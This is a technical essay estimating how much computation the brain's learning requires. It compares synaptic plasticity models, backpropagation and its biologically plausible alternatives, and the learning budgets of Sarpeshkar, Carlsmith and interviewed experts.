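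Run time also includes work unrelated to the chain. The program had to simulate the game and run the network to choose each move, and a round could last up to 500 moves, but it trained on only 64 examples at the end of the round. A system that learned from every move would have spent a larger share of its time on the chain.

The games may also have needed far fewer than thirty variables. Training lasted about 34 million updates, and by the same formula, a chain of ten variables would have had a longest timescale comfortably above that. Kaplanis and colleagues also switched on the return flow from deeper variables towards the weight so gradually that, for roughly half the variables, it was still off when training ended.

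Carlsmith's range is not a learning factor either, because the ordinary networks in the comparison were learning too. For the reference case, with two STDP updates of 2 FLOPs for each spike through a synapse, a 30-variable chain would give:

| How often the program computes the chain | Average FLOPs per update, including STDP | Learning factor |
|---|---|---|
| Never (STDP alone) | 2 | 5 |
| The whole chain once every 64 updates | About 4 | About 10 |
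| Each tube at its own pace | About 9 | About 18 |
| The whole chain at every update | About 150 | About 300 |

The update schedule matters more than the number of variables. A factor of 300 seems hard to justify, because nearly all the extra arithmetic is spent updating variables that have barely changed. If the brain's synapses do work like this, a factor of 10 to 20 is more reasonable.

### Molecules and ion channels

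A synapse contains much more machinery than a chain of a dozen variables. Networks of enzymes inside it respond to patterns of input on timescales from milliseconds to hours and help determine whether the synapse undergoes a lasting change. Upinder Bhalla's estimate of the chemical activity inside neurons amounts to about 1,000 FLOPs per spike in the reference case, which gives a learning factor of about 1,000. A model with ten interacting variables per synapse could reach the same total by updating each variable 100 times a second, at one FLOP per update.

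A chemical process that takes minutes could determine what a person remembers next year. Estimators often leave out such slow processes because they can't affect the next spike, but that only justifies leaving them out of the signalling term.

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, expects the brain to tune its ion channels, the pores that let charge through a neuron's membrane, as well as its synapses. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019*, he notes that improving a synapse requires some signal about how that synapse affects the neuron's firing. The cell could use the same signal to adjust its ion channels with no extra resources. Neurons have considerably more ion channels than synapses, and current techniques are very bad at measuring how the channels change.

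Kording's high-end estimate treats each neuron as a three-layer network that trains itself internally. This multiplies an estimate based on synapse count, 1e15 operations per second, by about 1e5, giving 1e20. But the estimate combines complex signalling with complex learning, and the signalling could account for most of it. Kording guesses that modelling a neuron's firing would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of compartments. Suppose there are 1,000, and the cell tunes ten types of channel in each one. At 5 FLOPs per adjustment and one adjustment a second, tuning takes 5e15 FLOP/s across the brain. Computing the voltages in those compartments every millisecond, at only 10 FLOPs each, takes 1e18 FLOP/s. Tuning the channels would then add less than 1% to the total.

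This assumes that the cell tunes channels as groups. Tuning each channel separately would take more compute, but cells replace their channels over days to weeks, so an individual channel is a poor place to store information.

### Whether the machinery computes anything

A synapse with many molecules doesn't necessarily do a lot of computation. Blake Richards pointed out that the machinery on the receiving side may mainly maintain a single weight. His best guess, in Open Philanthropy's notes, is that learning takes about ten times as much compute as signalling, if signalling is counted at one FLOP per spike, though he says the ratio could be higher or lower.

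Adam Marblestone gives an example of complex machinery that mainly keeps a circuit working. In a small, well-studied circuit in crabs, the activity of particular genes varies a lot between animals, but the circuit works in all of them. The levels of different genes rise and fall together within each crab, which suggests that the cells adjust many components to reach the same result. A program that modelled the result could leave out most of those adjustments.

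Marblestone thinks a synapse may be more complicated than a single weight. In Open Philanthropy's notes, he says it might be a state machine with dozens of states, whose response depends on factors such as recent spikes, ion concentrations and the mix of neuromodulators. Simulating a machine of that size takes little arithmetic. If it had 50 states and 100 possible combinations of inputs, a program could store every outcome in a table of 5,000 entries and look up the next state whenever an input arrived.

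This supports his view that a synapse is very unlikely to need thousands of FLOPs per spike. Because synapses are noisy, much of the extra arithmetic would only track random variation. The main weakness of the argument is that neuroscientists can't yet watch these molecules closely in a working brain. Marblestone acknowledges that better tools might reveal faster changes or more complicated logic.

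### How many strengths a synapse can have

Measurements of synapses give some idea of how much information a model has to update. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, compared synapses in rat hippocampus that the same axon had made on the same dendrite. Such synapses have had the same history of spikes on both sides, so a rule based on that history should leave them equally strong. They used size as a guide to strength, and took the differences within each group as a measure of how imprecise plasticity is. From this they estimated that a synapse can store at least 4.7 bits, or about 26 distinguishable strengths.

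*Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, a later study, found less precision in the mouse visual cortex. It models the size of each synapse as the sum of two parts, one that takes either of two values and one that varies continuously. When two synapses connected the same pair of neurons, the two-valued parts usually matched, but the continuous parts did not. The continuous part may therefore come mostly from random fluctuations, and the neurons' activity may determine only one bit. The two studies covered different brain regions, so both could be right.

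Neither study could detect hidden variables, because the size of a synapse shows only its present strength. Benna and Fusi's simulations suggest that these variables could still need little storage. The chain worked well when each variable had 35 possible values, and almost as well when the slower variables had progressively fewer, down to two for the slowest. If the number of values falls evenly from 35 to 2 over 12 variables, the whole synapse stores about 46 bits, less than two standard 32-bit numbers. Benna and Fusi's *Efficient online learning with low-precision synaptic variables* describes other simple designs whose capacity also grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses per neuron.

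Low precision reduces the compute needed for each update, but it also strengthens the case for hidden variables, because new memories quickly overwrite old ones when weights have only two values. If the result from the visual cortex holds across the brain, the cascade model may be a better guide than a long-chain model. A cascade synapse with two strengths and ten levels for each has only 20 states, and updating it takes a random number, a comparison and a table lookup.

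## The cost of learning from error gradients

The learning rules counted so far use information already at the synapse, sometimes with a reward signal that many synapses share. That may not be enough to learn a difficult skill. Suppose someone learning Portuguese mispronounces a word. Millions of neurons were active just before, many of them several connections away from the ones that move the mouth. Nothing at a synapse between two of these neurons shows whether that synapse contributed to the mistake. If it strengthens because its two neurons fired together, the mistake could become more likely.

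Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, compares it to working out which moves did most to win or lose a game of chess. A burst of dopamine solves only part of the problem, because it reaches helpful and unhelpful synapses alike. In a 2026 article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the neuroscientist Mark Harnett calls learning from this kind of feedback inefficient, because all the neurons and synapses get basically the same signal.

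Backpropagation, the method that trains almost all modern neural networks, calculates a gradient for each weight, which is how fast the network's error would rise if that weight increased slightly. Nobody knows whether the brain does anything similar, but the method works and its operations are easy to count.

### Forward and backward through one layer

Suppose an input neuron with activity 2 connects to a middle neuron through a weight of 0.5, and the middle neuron connects to an output neuron through a weight of 3. The middle neuron's activity is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the output is 1 × 3 = 3. If the correct output was 2, the output's error is 1. Backpropagation then works in reverse:

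- The gradient for the later weight is the output's error times the middle neuron's activity, 1 × 1 = 1.
- The middle neuron's own error is the output's error times the weight between them, 1 × 3 = 3.
- The gradient for the earlier weight is the middle neuron's error times the input, 3 × 2 = 6.

The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. If the step is 0.01 times the gradient, the weights become 0.44 and 2.99, and the output falls from 3 to about 2.63.

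In a full layer, every sending neuron connects to every receiving neuron. Let x be the list of the sending neurons' activities, W the matrix of weights, and e the list of the receiving neurons' errors. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped.

| Step | Formula | Work for each weight | FLOPs per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Wx | Multiply the weight by the sender's activity and add the result to the receiver's total | 2 |
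| Send errors back | Wᵀe | Multiply the weight by the receiver's error and add the result to the sender's error | 2 |
| Form weight changes | exᵀ | Multiply the receiver's error by the sender's activity and add the result to the changes from other examples | 2 |

A layer with 1,000 sending and 1,000 receiving neurons has a million weights. The forward pass takes 2 million FLOPs, and the backward pass, which consists of the other two steps, takes 4 million. Learning from an example requires both passes, so it takes three times as much compute as responding to it, which gives a learning factor of 3. Each neuron also applies a simple function to its total, but this adds little compute because it happens once per neuron instead of once per weight.

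In an analysis for Epoch AI, Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla found the same 2-to-1 ratio between backward and forward passes. They also counted the operations in running networks. Their counting tool missed some operations and counted others twice, but after corrections the ratios fitted the theory. The first layer is an exception, with a ratio of 1 to 1, because there is no earlier layer to send errors back to and the program can skip that step.

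### Why other estimates use a factor of 2

Carlsmith estimates that gradient methods multiply compute by about 2, on the grounds that the forward and backward passes through a network take roughly the same amount of compute. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019*, Pearlmutter, a computer scientist at Maynooth University, also gave 2 as a best guess but said the true figure could be higher or lower.

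A learning factor of 2 is right for the first layer, where the backward pass goes through the weights only once. In later layers it goes through them twice, once to find the errors of earlier neurons and once to find the weight changes. In Epoch AI's tests with large batches of examples, the factor was close to 2 for a network with nearly all its weights in the first layer and close to 3 for one with nearly all its weights in later layers. The brain has many stages of processing, so 3 is probably the better figure.

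The difference between a factor of 2 and a factor of 3 is small compared with the uncertainty about the signalling compute it multiplies. Pearlmutter thought that 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse, doubled for learning, sounded fairly reasonable. At the spike rate of the reference case, learning would then take 1e16 FLOP/s, 25 times the figure for STDP. A gradient method needs more compute when the signalling model is more complicated, because the program has to work backwards through every operation that affected the output. An STDP update takes the same 1 or 2 FLOPs however the model computes the neuron's voltage. Pearlmutter also mentioned work on automatic differentiation, in which software derives the backward pass from the forward program, and put its factor at six in the worst case.

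### Learning from one experience at a time

Machine learning systems usually process a batch of examples and combine the gradients before changing the weights. Changing a weight takes 2 FLOPs, one to multiply the gradient by the step size and one to add the result to the weight. With a batch of 1,000 examples, that is 0.002 FLOPs per weight per example. People have experiences one at a time, and if the brain changes its synapses after each one, the full 2 FLOPs per synapse apply to every experience. By Epoch AI's count, the ratio of backward to forward compute can then rise to 3 to 1, for a learning factor of 4.

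A program can avoid this increase and keep the factor at 3. With a single example, it has no other gradients to add up, which saves 1 FLOP per weight. It can also multiply each receiving neuron's error by the step size once, instead of at every weight, which saves another.

The increase is harder to avoid with Adam, a popular method that keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square. Epoch AI counts about 18 FLOPs per weight for each Adam update, so the factor for learning from single examples would be about 12.

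The reference case needs its own count, because a spike through a synapse takes only 1 FLOP there. Suppose each experience lasts a second, so that each synapse receives one spike on average, and one error passes back across it. Sending the error takes 2 FLOPs, because errors vary in size and the program has to multiply them by the weight. Changing the weight takes 1 more, because the sender's activity is 1 and the program can add the receiver's error directly. The total is 4 FLOPs per spike, or 4e14 FLOP/s, for a learning factor of 4. A program that collected the gradient before changing the weight in a separate step would need 6e14 FLOP/s, and one that used Adam would need about 2.1e15.

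### Errors at synapses that received no spike

Error signals may not be as rare as spikes. If a neuron stayed silent when firing would have improved the result, it should become easier to trigger. But it can get an error signal only if the program sends one back across synapses that carried no spike forward.

Spiking models often have this problem because a spike is all or nothing. A tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change whether a neuron fires, so the true gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Modellers get around this by calculating gradients as if firing increased smoothly as the voltage approaches the threshold, which gives neurons that almost fired gradients too.

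If errors cross every synapse at regular intervals, the compute for the reference case depends on how often they do it:

| Errors sent across each synapse | FLOP/s for sending errors | Learning factor |
|---|---|---|
| Once a second | 2e14 | 4 |
| 10 times a second | 2e15 | 22 |
| 100 times a second | 2e16 | 202 |
| 1,000 times a second | 2e17 | 2,002 |

The weight changes take 1 FLOP per spike in every row. Postponing the work is harder here than for traces, because each neuron's error depends on the errors of other neurons at that moment. But the estimate in the bottom row seems too high, because the consequences of an action often take tenths of a second to appear, so a model could probably update its errors much less often than its voltages.

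The brain could also send the errors straight from the output to every neuron. Sending 10 error signals to each of 1e11 neurons 1,000 times a second, with 2 FLOPs for each delivery, takes 2e15 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the figure in the bottom row.

The brain also has to send error signals, and if it sends them as ordinary spikes, the signalling estimate already includes them. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Adam Marblestone says that current theories of backpropagation in the brain assign the forward and backward passes to different parts of a neuron's dendrites. The error then has to change the processes used in the forward pass, but he doesn't expect this to take much compute. On this view, learning would add only about 1 FLOP per spike to the reference case, so the factor would be 2 after all.

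### What the alternatives cost

Backpropagation uses each weight in both directions, while a synapse sends fast signals in only one. A separate return connection would need the same strength as the forward one, and it is hard to see how two synapses in different places could stay matched. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that don't require matching strengths. The table counts FLOPs for an ordinary artificial layer, where the forward pass takes 2 FLOPs per weight.

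| Method | FLOPs per weight per example | Learning factor |
|---|---|---|
| Node perturbation | About 4 | About 2 |
| Direct feedback alignment | A little over 4 | A little over 2 |
| Backpropagation | 6 | 3 |
| Feedback alignment | 6 | 3 |
| Predictive coding, 20 settling steps | 82 | 41 |
| Second-order method with a million weights | At least 2 million | At least 1 million |

Node perturbation varies the activity of neurons at random and keeps the changes that lead to reward. It needs no backward pass, and Carlsmith puts its factor below 2. Comparing each noisy attempt with a noiseless one would raise the factor to about 3. The main disadvantage is that learning takes many more attempts. If 1,000 neurons vary at once, the effect of any one of them is hard to distinguish from the effects of the other 999, so the network may need about 1,000 times as many attempts to learn what each neuron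 did. Blake Richards told Open Philanthropy that people learn many tasks evolution couldn't have prepared them for, with less data than this kind of method would require. He favours a method whose compute grows with network size as backpropagation's does.

Feedback alignment sends errors back through fixed random weights, which become useful as the forward weights gradually adjust to them. The method takes as much arithmetic as backpropagation, plus memory for the second set of weights. Direct feedback alignment sends errors from the output straight to each layer, skipping the layers in between. With 10 outputs, this takes 20,000 FLOPs for a layer of 1,000 neurons, compared with 2 million for sending errors back from one layer of that size to another.

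In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and the neurons adjust their activity over many small steps to reduce the prediction errors. Each step takes 4 FLOPs per weight, because predictions are sent one way and errors the other. Updating the weights at the end takes another 2. With T steps, the total is 4T + 2 FLOPs per weight, and the learning factor is 2T + 1 if a network with fixed weights could respond after a single forward pass. If that network also had to settle over T steps, as a brain might to recognise what it sees, the settling would count as signalling. With 20 steps, learning would then raise the total only from 80 to 82 FLOPs per weight, a factor of about 1.03.

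Second-order methods also use the curvature of the error, which is how each gradient changes as the weights change. This can help them choose better steps, but the full curvature has one entry for every pair of weights. The example layer's million weights would give a trillion entries, and 1e14 synapses would give 1e28. Using each of those 1e28 entries just once a second would take at least 1e28 FLOP/s. Approximations reduce the compute by leaving out most of the entries. Paul Christiano thought it extremely implausible that the brain uses a second-order method, and Marblestone had seen no proposal for how it could.

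### Learning from what happened earlier

A network with loops is harder to train, because a weight can affect the output long after a signal first passes through it. *E-prop on SpiNNaker 2* names two main machine learning methods for training such networks, backpropagation through time and real-time recurrent learning.

Backpropagation through time treats each time-step as another layer. The learning factor is still about 3, but the program has to store the state of every neuron at every step until the backward pass. For 1e11 neurons and 1-millisecond steps, that is 1e14 values per second. An hour of experience would require storing 3,600 values for every synapse in the reference case. The program also has to go through the stored values in reverse order. For these reasons, Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*,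 consider it very unlikely that the brain uses this method.

Real-time recurrent learning avoids storing the network's past states, but it requires far more arithmetic than the forward pass. A network of n units in which every unit connects to every other has about n² weights. For each unit and each weight, the method tracks how much the unit's present state depends on that weight, so it keeps about n³ numbers. Each of these numbers depends on n others from the previous step, because any unit can pass on a weight's influence. Updating them all therefore takes time proportional to n⁴ per step. With 1,000 units, that is about 2e12 FLOPs, a million times the forward pass.

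E-prop, the method that Bellec and colleagues propose, keeps one eligibility trace for each weight and so takes time proportional to n². It uses this formula:

gradient for the weight from neuron i to neuron j = sum over time of Lⱼ(t) × eⱼᵢ(t)

Here eⱼᵢ is the synapse's eligibility trace, which records how the weight has affected neuron j's firing through that neuron's own internal state. Lⱼ is a learning signal specific to neuron j. The formula is exact if Lⱼ includes every later effect of the neuron's spikes, but those effects have not happened yet when the synapse needs the signal. E-prop therefore uses only the current output errors and ignores effects that pass through other neurons first. For a simple neuron, each step takes about 2 FLOPs per synapse to update the trace and 2 to add its product with the learning signal to the weight change. With 1,000 units, that is about 4e6 FLOPs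 per step, for a learning factor of about 3.

At 1,000 steps a second, the same rule would need 4e17 FLOP/s for 1e14 synapses, because it computes something at every synapse on every step, whether or not a spike arrives. In *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks*, Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues (2025) postpone each synapse's work until its next spike, as earlier programs did for voltage-based rules, and have each neuron keep a record of its recent learning signals. They point out that the most common firing rate in the human cortex is around 3 spikes per second, which leaves over 300 steps between spikes at a synapse.

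Sharing the work among a neuron's synapses could reduce the arithmetic further. The learning signal is specific to the receiving neuron, so a simple neuron needs only one running total for all its incoming synapses, as with continuous dopamine. The update would then take about 5 FLOPs per spike in the reference case, for a factor of about 6, not counting the compute for delivering the learning signals. When Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues ran networks of up to 2 million neurons, e-prop took longer than STDP, which took longer than fixed weights.

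### How well these methods learn

Bellec and colleagues tested e-prop on recordings of sentences from 630 speakers, using networks of 800 and 2,400 neurons. The easier task was to identify which of 61 speech sounds occurred in each 10-millisecond slice, and the harder one was to transcribe the sounds of the whole sentence. E-prop performed nearly as well as backpropagation through time on both.

They also copied an experiment in which a rodent runs down a virtual corridor, sees cues on its left and right, and must turn towards the side that had more. The cues came in roughly the first second of each 2,250-millisecond trial, and the learning signals came only in the last 150 milliseconds. E-prop learned the task, though it took somewhat longer than backpropagation through time. It succeeded because some of the model's neurons had firing thresholds that rose after each spike and recovered slowly,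 so their eligibility traces still held information about the cues. Without these neurons, even backpropagation through time failed.

E-prop can also learn from one experience at a time. Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from spikes, changing the weights after each example. A more lifelike version that changed the weights at every spike reached the same accuracy. On the corridor task, however, they found that averaging over batches improved performance, so e-prop may need more experiences when it learns from them one at a time.

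*Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) describes a model in which each neuron has a separate dendrite compartment. This compartment calculates an error locally, as the difference between excitation from higher layers and inhibition from nearby neurons. The model could adjust the right synapses across several layers.

These are good results for such restricted methods, but the tasks are tiny by current standards. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026) argues that only backpropagation has both a mathematical basis for expecting human-level learning and working systems that demonstrate it, and that no alternative has replaced it in the most capable models. This is a strong reason to use backpropagation when estimating the compute for a machine that only has to match human performance. It is weaker evidence about how the brain learns, because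 the brain could use a method nobody has thought of.

### Whether the brain uses gradients

The best recent evidence in favour comes from *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature* published in February 2026. In most experiments, nobody knows which neurons should fire more for the animal to do better, so the researchers chose the neurons themselves. They connected two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a rewarded angle, and activity in the other turned it away.

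While six mice learned to control the pattern, the researchers compared activity in each neuron's outer dendrites with activity near its cell body. When the pattern was moving towards the target, the dendritic signals were relatively strong in the helpful neurons and relatively weak in the unhelpful ones. When it was moving away, this reversed. Each neuron was therefore getting signals that depended on its own role in the task, which a single burst of dopamine could not provide. When the researchers used light to activate inhibitory cells that act on these dendrites, the signals disappeared and the mice learned less well.

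This fits backpropagation, but also other methods that give each neuron its own signal. Unlike the signals in standard backpropagation, the dendritic signals followed changes in the error instead of the error itself. Francioni and colleagues say that the signals may help with moment-to-moment processing instead of instructing synapses to change. The effect of inhibiting the dendrites on learning doesn't rule that out, because inhibition could disturb both processing and the instructions to synapses.

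*Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues, 2026) looked for backpropagation in human brain recordings. The researchers used scans of eight people who each viewed 10,000 scenes, and magnetic recordings, which have much finer timing, of four people who viewed 22,500 images. They tested whether the gradients inside eight artificial vision models could predict the brain's responses to the same images.

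The gradients predicted the responses and added information that the models' forward activity lacked, mainly in higher visual areas between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after an image appeared. But the matches did not follow the order of backpropagation, which computes errors in the last layer first and then works back. Gradients from all layers of the main model best matched the brain recordings at about the same moment, and early visual areas matched gradients from deep layers better than those from shallow ones. Raugel and colleagues conclude that the brain probably learns its representations in a fundamentally different way from deep networks.

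That is evidence against a wave of errors travelling backwards through the visual system one stage at a time. It is weaker evidence against errors that arrive continuously at dendrites, which need not produce such a wave. The participants were also only looking at pictures, so their brains may not have been learning anything that resembled the models' training goals. Neither type of recording can detect signals at individual synapses.

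Some sceptics think the idea is misguided. Carlsmith cites a remark by David Pfau, a machine learning researcher, that people will one day regard theories of backpropagation in the brain as they now regard the luminiferous aether, the substance physicists once thought carried light. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) gives more specific objections. Neurons in the cortex send signals mainly in one direction, and the chemical signals that travel back across synapses are too slow and diffuse to carry precise gradients. According to Dale's principle, a neuron also releases the same transmitter at all its synapses, so errors, which can be positive or negative, would need separate excitatory and inhibitory pathways.

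These objections are strong against a literal copy of backpropagation but weaker against the approximations, because separate feedback connections can carry errors without any signal travelling backwards across a synapse. Bellec and colleagues also trained a sparsely connected network that obeyed Dale's principle, with separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and it still learned the corridor task. But this result shows only that the brain could learn this way, and Marblestone warns against assuming that the brain uses gradients at all.

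## Adding learning to the total and checking it against energy use

Adding learning to the total should be simple arithmetic once an estimator knows how many operations an update takes and how often updates happen. Sarpeshkar and Carlsmith have both published budgets that include learning. The amounts for learning are similar, but learning looks much more important in one budget than in the other because their signalling figures differ.

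### Sarpeshkar's budget

Sarpeshkar's 2010 budget has 240 trillion synapses that each receive 5 spikes per second, or 1.2e15 spikes through synapses per second. Each of those spikes takes about 50 FLOPs:

| Work at each spike | FLOPs | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by the synaptic weight | 1 | 1.2e15 |
| Modelling how the synapse's effect rises and falls over 20 milliseconds | 40 | 4.8e16 |
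| Learning | 10 | 1.2e16 |
| Total | 51 | 6.1e16 |

Deciding when neurons fire adds very little. Carlsmith reads the budget as allowing 1,200 FLOPs per firing decision, with a decision needed only when a neuron fires. For 1e11 neurons, that comes to 6e14 FLOP/s, about 1% of the total.

Sarpeshkar assumes a minimum of 10 FLOPs for learning and doesn't derive it from a particular rule. The figure still looks sensible because it falls between the counts for two specific rules. Ordinary STDP takes about 4 FLOPs for each spike through a synapse, counting the updates at both neurons, and a calcium-based rule takes at least 20.

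The other inputs are less certain. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Adam Marblestone isn't sure how Sarpeshkar arrived at 40 FLOPs for the time course. He doubts that a model needs the exact shape of the time course or has to recompute it for every spike, and expects that it could simplify or skip this step. If the step took no FLOPs, learning's share of the total would rise from a fifth to ten elevenths, even though the estimate for learning itself stayed the same.

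The firing rate of 5 spikes per second is also high, well above what Lennie's energy calculations allow. At Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes per second, the same calculation would give a total of about 2e15 FLOP/s, including 4e14 for learning.

### Carlsmith's budget

Carlsmith allows less than 1 FLOP for learning per spike through a synapse at the low end, 1 to 10 in the middle and 100 at the high end. With 1e13 to 1e15 of these spikes per second, learning takes from less than 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith also allows 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s each for synaptic transmission and firing decisions, and gives the same range for the total. Adding the three ranges would give about 3e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith calls that sum "misleadingly precise".

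This is fine as rounding, because the range covers four orders of magnitude and tripling both ends hardly matters. Learning can still be a large part of the total, though. Adding 10 FLOPs per spike to the reference case raises it from 1e14 to 1.1e15 FLOP/s. Both figures are inside the range, but the factor of 11 between them matters to anyone who needs a single number.

The three ranges aren't independent either. Carlsmith explains that they all started from one default model with 1 FLOP per spike, plus 10 to 100 times as much for things the model might be missing. They are so similar because Carlsmith built them this way, so their agreement isn't evidence that transmission and learning take similar amounts of compute.

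Carlsmith gives four reasons for the learning budget: how slowly many changes happen, how much compute known learning rules need, energy use and expert opinion.

The low end assumes that learning is slow enough for a program to skip most updates. One version of STDP does this by changing only the weights between recently active neurons, which takes about 0.2 FLOPs per spike. But Carlsmith's own appendix puts the likely minimum at a few FLOPs per spike because of short-term plasticity. A learning budget below 1 FLOP is therefore possible but optimistic, unless the transmission budget includes short-term plasticity.

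The high-end estimate of 100 FLOPs per spike is enough for most known learning rules, including STDP, calcium-based rules and a chain of hidden variables updated at sensible intervals. It isn't enough to update the whole chain every time, or to update every synapse each millisecond.

Gradient methods fit less well, because their compute grows with the compute for signalling. If signalling takes 2e17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's ranges for transmission and firing decisions together, tripling that to include learning adds 4e17 FLOP/s. Learning adds much more if neurons are more complicated. David Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) needed a seven-layer artificial network to predict the output of one detailed model neuron, which Carlsmith scales up to about 2e21 FLOP/s for the brain. Applying gradient methods to all of that computation would add about 4e21 FLOP/s at the same factor of 3. Carlsmith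 acknowledges that multiplying a high signalling estimate would give a higher figure for learning.

Carlsmith also argues that ignorance about how the brain learns isn't in itself a reason to expect a large number. That seems right for a best guess, but a budget that is supposed to be enough should leave room for unlikely possibilities that would require a lot of compute. Carlsmith allows for them, giving a 20% chance that a model with a unit for every neuron and synapse would need between 1e17 and 1e21 FLOP/s, and a 5% chance that it would need more. One reason for the 20% is that synapses might change in important ways every millisecond, including through learning.

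### What the experts said

The experts' figures are easy to misquote, because each one comes with its own assumption about signalling.

- Blake Richards, in Open Philanthropy's notes, thinks it reasonable to budget an order of magnitude for learning on top of roughly one FLOP per spike, or possibly a bit more. He adds that the figure could be higher or lower.
- Barak Pearlmutter, in Open Philanthropy's notes, thinks that 100 FLOPs per spike with a factor of two for learning sounds fairly reasonable.
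- Marblestone, in Open Philanthropy's notes, expects both three-factor rules and methods like backpropagation to stay within an order of magnitude or two of an estimate based on 1 FLOP per spike.

In the reference case, these become:

| Source | Signalling per spike | Learning per spike | Learning factor | FLOP/s for learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarpeshkar | 41 | 10 | 1.24 | 1e15 |
| Pearlmutter | 100 | 100 | 2 | 1e16 |
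| Richards | About 1 | About 10 | About 11 | 1e15 |
| Marblestone | 1 | Up to 10–100 | Up to about 10–100 | Up to 1e15–1e16 |

Pearlmutter's factor of 2 sounds modest next to Richards's order of magnitude, but it allows ten times as much compute for learning.

Pearlmutter's 100 FLOPs is also more a cautious estimate than a best guess. He calls 100 full-precision operations per spike pretty pessimistic, because a synapse probably stores very little information and one full-precision operation is equivalent to many 4-bit ones. For low-precision operations, he thinks 1 to 100 is about right. At the bottom of that range, his factor of two would add only 1 FLOP for learning.

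Richards's figure of an order of magnitude is a bit surprising, because he also says that a method like backpropagation adds only a small constant factor, and he thinks the brain probably uses something with similar scaling. In the count for the reference case, such a method adds about 3 FLOPs per spike. His figure allows for more, which is sensible since he thinks the field disagrees about how sophisticated the brain's learning algorithms are.

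These opinions are weaker evidence than their rough agreement suggests. Carlsmith chose people for their relevant expertise and willingness to talk, and found some of them through other interviewees or professional connections. He warns that the sample wasn't representative and plausibly favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. Marblestone was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and read a draft of the report, so his agreement with its range isn't fully independent.

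Carlsmith also reports that some experts were agnostic or open to much higher numbers. One of them, Eric Jonas, was unconvinced by every argument he had heard for a limit on how much information a neuron can store. Marblestone thinks it very unlikely that a large number of neuroscientists would ever agree on a FLOP/s figure, and he sees a substantial probability that his own estimates rest on some basic mistake.

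### Why a learning factor needs a baseline

Because the learning factor is a ratio, it depends as much on signalling as on learning:

| FLOPs per spike for signalling | Factor if learning takes 10 FLOPs | FLOPs for learning if the factor is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 41 | 1.24 | 41 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 100 |

Adding ten FLOPs for learning multiplies the simplest budget by 11 but increases Sarpeshkar's by only about a quarter. A claim that learning multiplies the brain's compute by ten can therefore be based on the same learning rule as a claim that it adds about 25%.

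The factor also depends on the compute needed for firing decisions, which the reference case leaves out. Including them with the popular simplified neuron model that needs about 1e15 FLOP/s across the brain would raise signalling from 1e14 to 1.1e15 FLOP/s. Adding ten FLOPs per spike for learning would then multiply the total by about 1.9 instead of 11. With the more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks ions flowing through the neuron's membrane and needs about 1e17 FLOP/s, the factor would be 1.01.

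It is a mistake to combine one source's factor with another's baseline. Applying Richards's order of magnitude to Pearlmutter's 100 FLOPs would give 1,000 FLOPs per spike for learning. Neither of them suggested a figure like that, and it is close to the thousands of FLOPs per spike that Marblestone would find very strange.

How to include learning in the total depends on the learning rule. The FLOPs for STDP don't depend on the neuron model, so an estimator should add them to the total. For a gradient method, the estimator should instead multiply the total by a factor. If the rule is unknown, doing both calculations is safer than applying one factor everywhere.

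### Counting the same work twice

Short-term plasticity is the easiest thing to count twice, because it can fall under both learning and transmission. Carlsmith lists it under learning, and the 1 to 10 FLOPs in the middle of the learning budget are partly meant to cover it. But when Carlsmith asked Pearlmutter about spikes crossing synapses, Pearlmutter pointed out that the chance of a synapse releasing transmitter depends on its recent spikes, which is short-term plasticity. Marblestone also lists recent spiking as something that could affect a synapse's response.

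The overlap could be as large as the learning budget. A simple model of short-term plasticity tracks how much transmitter the synapse has left and how readily the synapse releases it, which takes about 10 FLOPs per spike. To check for this overlap, an estimator can switch off the learning part of the model and send two spikes through a synapse in quick succession. If the first spike changes the synapse in a way that alters the second spike's effect, the transmission budget already covers short-term plasticity.

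Another risk is double counting the spikes that replay memories or carry errors. A firing rate derived from the brain's energy use, like Lennie's, already includes these spikes, so sending them requires no extra FLOPs in the estimate. The compute for the weight changes they cause still has to be added.

If a fifth of all spikes in the reference case carry errors or replay memories, the signalling figure of 1e14 FLOP/s already includes 2e13 for those spikes. The learning term should then cover only the changes to the weights, so it is smaller than the total compute the brain uses to learn. Carlsmith similarly notes that much of the brain's ordinary signalling may be for what most people would call learning.

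It helps to check where the firing rate came from. A rate recorded in awake animals doing a task would leave out replay during sleep. A signalling estimate based on one forward pass through an artificial network would also leave out the error signals. In those cases, the estimator should add what is missing.

Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that affect whole groups of cells, could be counted under learning or under other signalling. Carlsmith notes that the learning budget may already cover some of what they do, because they play a key role in plasticity. An estimator can check by identifying what each chemical changes. If dopamine changes only synaptic weights, its effects belong under learning. If it also makes neurons easier to excite, that effect needs its own compute, but both parts of the model can use the same dopamine level.

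Counting the dopamine level twice would barely change the total, because updating one value for every 1,000 neurons each millisecond takes only about 1e11 operations per second. Counting dopamine's effect twice at every synapse would add much more, because the extra operations would grow with the number of synapses.

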